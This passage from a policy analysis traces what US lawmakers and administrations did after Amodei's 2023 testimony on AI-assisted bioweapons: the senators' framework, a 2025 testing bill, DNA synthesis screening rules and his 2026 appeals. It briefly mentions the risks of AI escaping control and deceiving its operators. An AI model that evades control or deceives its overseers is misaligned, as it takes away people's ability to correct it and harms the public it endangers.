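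Amodei had also distinguished between current and future open models at the hearing, so weak evidence about 2023 models doesn't refute him.

A commenter who supported open models thought it was a losing argument to insist that AI would never help with biological weapons, because AI was becoming useful for almost everything. Paper is also useful in a weapons laboratory, and nobody would ban it, so the commenter wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than with other work. Another person suggested comparing how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. This comparison is better because a tool that speeds up all of biology equally could still favour whichever side has the easier job.

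*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* attempts the kind of calculation that 1a3orn found missing. It estimates that releasing open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, compared with a world where only well-protected closed models could do so. Most of these deaths come from a small increase, somewhat above 0.1 percentage points a year, in the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase about three times as large, or deadlier pandemics. The result also depends heavily on the number of fairly competent bioterrorists, which the paper treats as very uncertain.

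Later experiments have satisfied 1a3orn's first test better than the second, because they have shown much clearer benefits from LLMs on written tasks than in laboratory work.

### Did catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Another objection is that talk of disasters distracts from harms that AI is already causing. The Washington Times reported that the day before the hearing, Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged President Biden to seek further promises from AI companies on sexual images made without consent, facial recognition and social scoring. Warner wanted these in addition to the White House commitments, so he did not think the government had to choose between addressing current harms and preventing disasters.

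The hearing gives the objection little support. In the first four of their nine turns questioning the witnesses, senators asked about elections, corporate power, scams, privacy and musicians' work, and none asked about a biological danger until the fifth. The objection fits the press coverage better. Bartz's article described senators as focused on a biological attack and left out cloned voices, fake election videos and the Kenyan workers.

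Still, Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, partly because the short-term ones were already getting attention. He in effect answered the objection by describing safety testing as "a scaffolding on which we can build lots of different concerns", including misinformation. A law written for biological weapons could then help with present harms too. This argument is convincing for problems that a test can find in a model, such as bias, but testing would not help a badly paid worker in Kenya or a singer whose voice someone has copied.

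Wimbish and Dayen also asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. Russell had told Blackburn in 2023 that existing law was not sufficient for AI, but his example was mostly about poor enforcement. He estimated that companies committed hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year, or possibly a trillion, by making automated calls to people on the national Do Not Call list. His example supports enforcing old laws as well as writing new ones. Enforcement works less well against a biological attack, because punishing the attacker would not stop the disease from spreading.

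## What Congress and governments did afterwards

After July 2023, senators and two presidents proposed or adopted measures that resembled what Amodei had asked for. This doesn't show that his testimony caused them, because the White House may have heard a similar warning before the hearing from Casagrande, whose firm tested Anthropic's models. He took his test tubes to the White House in the spring of 2023, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bloomberg Law describes him briefing officials on the many ways AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. The date of his visit comes from one later account.

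The two warnings were not independent. Casagrande's firm was probably helping Anthropic with its six months of testing at the time, and Anthropic also briefed officials privately. The tests could therefore have influenced the executive branch even if nobody there watched the hearing.

A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center cites Amodei's written statement in its notes, along with a September 2022 news story in which Eric Schmidt, a former Google executive, called AI-powered biological warfare the "biggest issue". In November 2023, Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* mentioned the testimony alongside a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris about "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions." These citations by researchers and reporters aren't evidence that officials acted on the testimony.

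### The senators' framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law about six weeks after the hearing. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

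CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five pillars: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) explains that developers of sophisticated models, or of models for high-risk uses, would have to register with the body. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* adds that the body could audit companies seeking licences, and that people could sue AI companies for harm. The senators also wanted to make clear that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI.

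| Request at the hearing | Witnesses who made it | Place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful AI | Bengio, Russell | First pillar |
| Testing by outsiders | Amodei, Russell | Audits by the oversight body |
| Liability for dangerous releases | Russell | Second pillar, including private lawsuits |
| Keeping AI technology from adversaries | Amodei | Third pillar, through export controls and sanctions |
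| Public money for the science of measurement | Amodei | Not a pillar |
| Recalls of dangerous models | Amodei, Russell | Not a pillar |
| Secure laboratories in several countries | Bengio | Not a pillar |

The framework matches the witnesses' requests quite well, but the senators had wanted much of it before anyone testified, including licences, outside audits, a regulator and lawsuits against AI companies. The witnesses may have strengthened the case for these ideas.

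Amodei's testimony is more likely to have influenced export controls than any other policy, because his first recommendation shared their aim of keeping American technology out of the wrong hands. But the government had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so the senators probably did not need him to suggest the idea.

None of the five pillars mentions biology. They also leave out the two requests Amodei made because he believed early safety tests would often be wrong. He wanted money to improve the tests and a way to withdraw a model that had passed one and then proved dangerous. A licensing body might have been able to do the second by cancelling the developer's licence.

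AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, marks the framework as not enacted.

### The bill to test advanced AI

In September 2025, two years after the framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill with a narrower purpose, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and parameters. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The government's testers would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and would bring in independent assessors where feasible.

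Of the two senators' proposals, this bill comes closest to Amodei's second recommendation, compulsory safety tests with a power to stop the release of models that failed, but it doesn't include that power. It bans developers from releasing a model unless they have joined the programme and supplied the information the department wants, but it doesn't require the model to pass the tests. A company could cooperate fully, receive a report describing a serious danger and still release the model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that a model would have to meet safety criteria first, but the bill's text contains no such requirement.

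The bill would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as the main reporting rule in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model three years later with an eighth of the computing power, and the bill would not cover the new model. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass another law for it to take effect.

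The bill does not mention biology either. The dangers it lists include AI that escapes control or deceives its operators, threats to infrastructure, damage to labour markets, and "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, terrorist organisations or other adversaries of the government. A biological weapon could fall under weaponization, though it is less clear that a lone attacker would count as an adversary of the government. The bill would also have the department prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". This provision is much closer to Bengio's main subject in 2023 than to Amodei's.

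The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the day the senators introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) records no later action. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

Other senators were then negotiating a stronger law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking care to prevent harm and override state AI laws. It would also let the government block unsafe models, a power Amodei had wanted it to have in 2023. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.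 Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes Congress's lack of progress partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Hawley disagreed with much of his party on regulating AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at a hearing on September 30, he announced an upcoming bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents.

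Congress considered many proposals on AI but enacted neither the framework nor the testing bill. Senator Schumer held his forums on AI in 2023, and *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), has an appendix of about 15 pages on biosecurity and AI bills. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes. Blumenthal had raised that harm at the 2023 hearing. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

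### Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, three months after the hearing, Biden signed an executive order on AI that paid much more attention to biology than the senators had. Developers of the largest models had to give the government the results of their safety tests, including any tests of whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop or use biological weapons. The computing threshold for reporting was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also required officials to study how AI could increase biological threats and to write rules for screening orders for synthetic DNA.

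Amodei had asked for mandatory tests, but the order only required companies to report tests, not that their models pass them. Like his testimony, the order covered the risk of lower barriers to biological weapons, but the White House had already used almost the same language in the voluntary commitments four days before he testified. The order is therefore better evidence of what the White House already believed than of what it learned from the hearing.

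Biology was most prominent in the work of the White House, which had heard from Casagrande and negotiated the commitments. It was less prominent in the proposals of the senators who sat through the hearing, which suggests that the hearing was not the main way the warning spread. The comparison is rough, since the two senators also wanted a law that covered many other subjects.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The reporting rules had lasted less than 15 months and ended before the period Amodei's forecast covered.

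### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories can order custom DNA from specialised companies. In screening, the company checks who the customer is and compares the order with known dangerous sequences before making it. This practice is much older than the worry about chatbots. Companies began developing screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

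Screening would still work if Amodei's forecast came true, because a person who got all the missing knowledge from an open-weight model that no company can monitor would still need materials. Panjabi wrote in October 2026 that synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory were barriers that AI "has not yet dissolved".

The Biden White House published its framework for screening synthetic DNA orders on April 29, 2024. Researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from companies that followed the rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, a federal health agency. Companies had to declare that they checked customers and sequences, kept records and reported suspicious orders. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a forum post, says Biden's order called for the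 framework to reduce the risks of people misusing advanced AI. Concern about AI therefore clearly played a part, but Amodei's testimony may not have, since screening was not among his three recommendations.

On May 5, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework by that August. A White House official later told The Washington Post that the old policy was inadequate and technically limited. The replacement came out 15 months late, on November 5, 2026, so the rules were in doubt for almost the whole period in which Amodei had expected the danger to arrive.

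The new policy is stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that NIST will now test companies' screening systems instead of relying on the companies' word. Machines that print DNA in laboratories will have to refuse any job that an approved system has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

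It still applies only to people who take federal research money. NTI thinks companies that serve both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but companies with only private customers have little reason to pay for it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it but found some of the important wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also wanted more money for vaccines and hospitals, because screening is only one defence.

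A future president could replace this policy as easily as Trump replaced the last one. A law would be harder to undo and could cover private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a screening bill early in 2026, and a bipartisan House bill followed on August 31, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Klobuchar had heard Amodei testify, but she asked about elections and scams. The hearing may have influenced her bill, though there is no public evidence that it did.

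In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes political support for screening to national security concerns in both parties, companies that want legal requirements, and biosecurity incidents. She also describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. American rules could spread without a treaty if they require foreign companies that sell in the United States to screen orders.

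### Testers and biosecurity staff

The federal government's main testing body for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Amodei had told the senators that NIST should get more money to measure AI, so CAISI is close to what he wanted. But a company can release a model in the United States without CAISI's approval.

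CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI also test specialised biological design tools, including those that no company sells. This would extend CAISI's testing beyond the general-purpose LLMs that Amodei warned about and address more of Matheny's concern about worse weapons.

Testing is of little use if nobody in government can act on the results. In August 2026, three former officials told The Washington Post that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term, and that at times under Trump nobody there worked on it full-time. The few people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The Trump administration also removed the entire staff of the White House pandemic office and closed a health security unit at the National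 Security Council. The officials spoke anonymously, and two had served under both presidents.

The White House had begun to rebuild by then, reviving the pandemic office in the spring, when Ebola was spreading in Africa. OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risk. Officials were reportedly starting a new initiative with the health department. A White House official said the administration's commitment to dealing with the risks was "clear and ongoing".

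The newspaper instead attributes the administration's new interest in overseeing AI to hacking. In the spring of 2026, new models proved able to break into computer networks, and officials accepted the kind of pre-release checks they had previously rejected. This seems to have done more to change their minds than three years of warnings about biology. Amodei had suspected in 2023 that hacking would pose a similar problem, but he had asked the senators to concentrate on biological risks.

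The administration still preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump published an AI safety accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objected that it mostly lets companies decide their own safeguards and when a risk is serious enough to act on. Four of the six companies had made similar promises to Biden in July 2023.

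### Amodei's appeals in 2026

On June 3, 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, asked Congress in an open letter to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. Life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials also signed the letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduced. The signatories also wanted companies to keep records of what they sold and to whom, so that investigators could trace an order after an incident.

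*Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers protecting the public would "meaningfully erode". In 2023 Amodei had warned of a "substantial risk" that models would supply all the missing pieces by July 2026. A month before that period ended, he signed this milder warning, which did not say when the erosion might happen. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, since dozens of people had to agree on the wording, and he had expressed more alarm in his own essay that January. But the signatories did not treat his 2023 forecast as having already come true.

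Amodei's 2023 recommendations concerned AI companies, their hardware and public funding for measuring AI, whereas the letter asked Congress to regulate companies that sell DNA. The letter is weak evidence of self-interest on Amodei's part, even though others would bear most of the cost. Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed it, probably because firms that already screen would like their competitors to do the same. Amodei also called for compulsory outside testing of AI models that month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

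Congress had not acted on the letter by the autumn. In October, Panjabi wrote that the Senate bill had been stuck since January. In November, NTI hoped that supporters would combine the House and Senate bills and pass them early in the next Congress.

On September 23, Amodei spoke by video to the UN Security Council. He suggested that countries first agree on limited measures, such as a ban on making biological weapons with AI. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France had called the meeting, the Council's first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. The two main risks Amodei named were that people such as bioterrorists would misuse AI and that developers would be unable to control their models. In 2023 he had put loss of control among the more distant risks.

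In 2023 Amodei recommended American laws, and he justified the first recommendation partly by the need to preserve the American lead. Bengio was the witness who wanted international cooperation and rules that China would accept. Amodei was seeking the agreement of China and Russia when he asked the Council to act, since either country can veto its resolutions.

A ban might change little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited countries from developing these weapons since 1975, with or without AI, and American law has made it a crime for individuals since 1990. The convention's main weakness is that it has no inspectors to check whether countries obey. A new agreement would be more useful if it made governments test AI models or require safeguards, and it would need a way to deal with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A narrow ban could still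 be a sensible start, because few governments would want to defend making biological weapons with AI.

### His three recommendations in December 2026

| What Amodei recommended in July 2023 | What the government did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the AI supply chain, including chips and finished models | Blumenthal and Hawley proposed export controls. Biden tightened existing limits on chip exports in October 2023, and Trump relaxed some of them in 2025. | Partly done. Export limits change with the administration, and Congress has not made frontier developers meet strict cybersecurity standards. |
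| Require safety tests during training and before release, and stop the release of models that fail | Biden made large developers report their test results, and Trump revoked the order. The 2025 testing bill stayed in committee. The Trump administration reportedly drafted a compulsory assessment in May 2026, then made it voluntary. | Not done. Companies test their models and CAISI can examine them, but no federal law requires a model to pass. |
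| Fund the science of measuring AI, through NIST and a National AI Research Resource | NIST gained a centre for testing AI. Biden's order led to a pilot version of the research resource. The 2026 screening policy gave NIST more work. | Partly done. The testing centre exists, but NIST's new screening duties depend on money it may not receive. |
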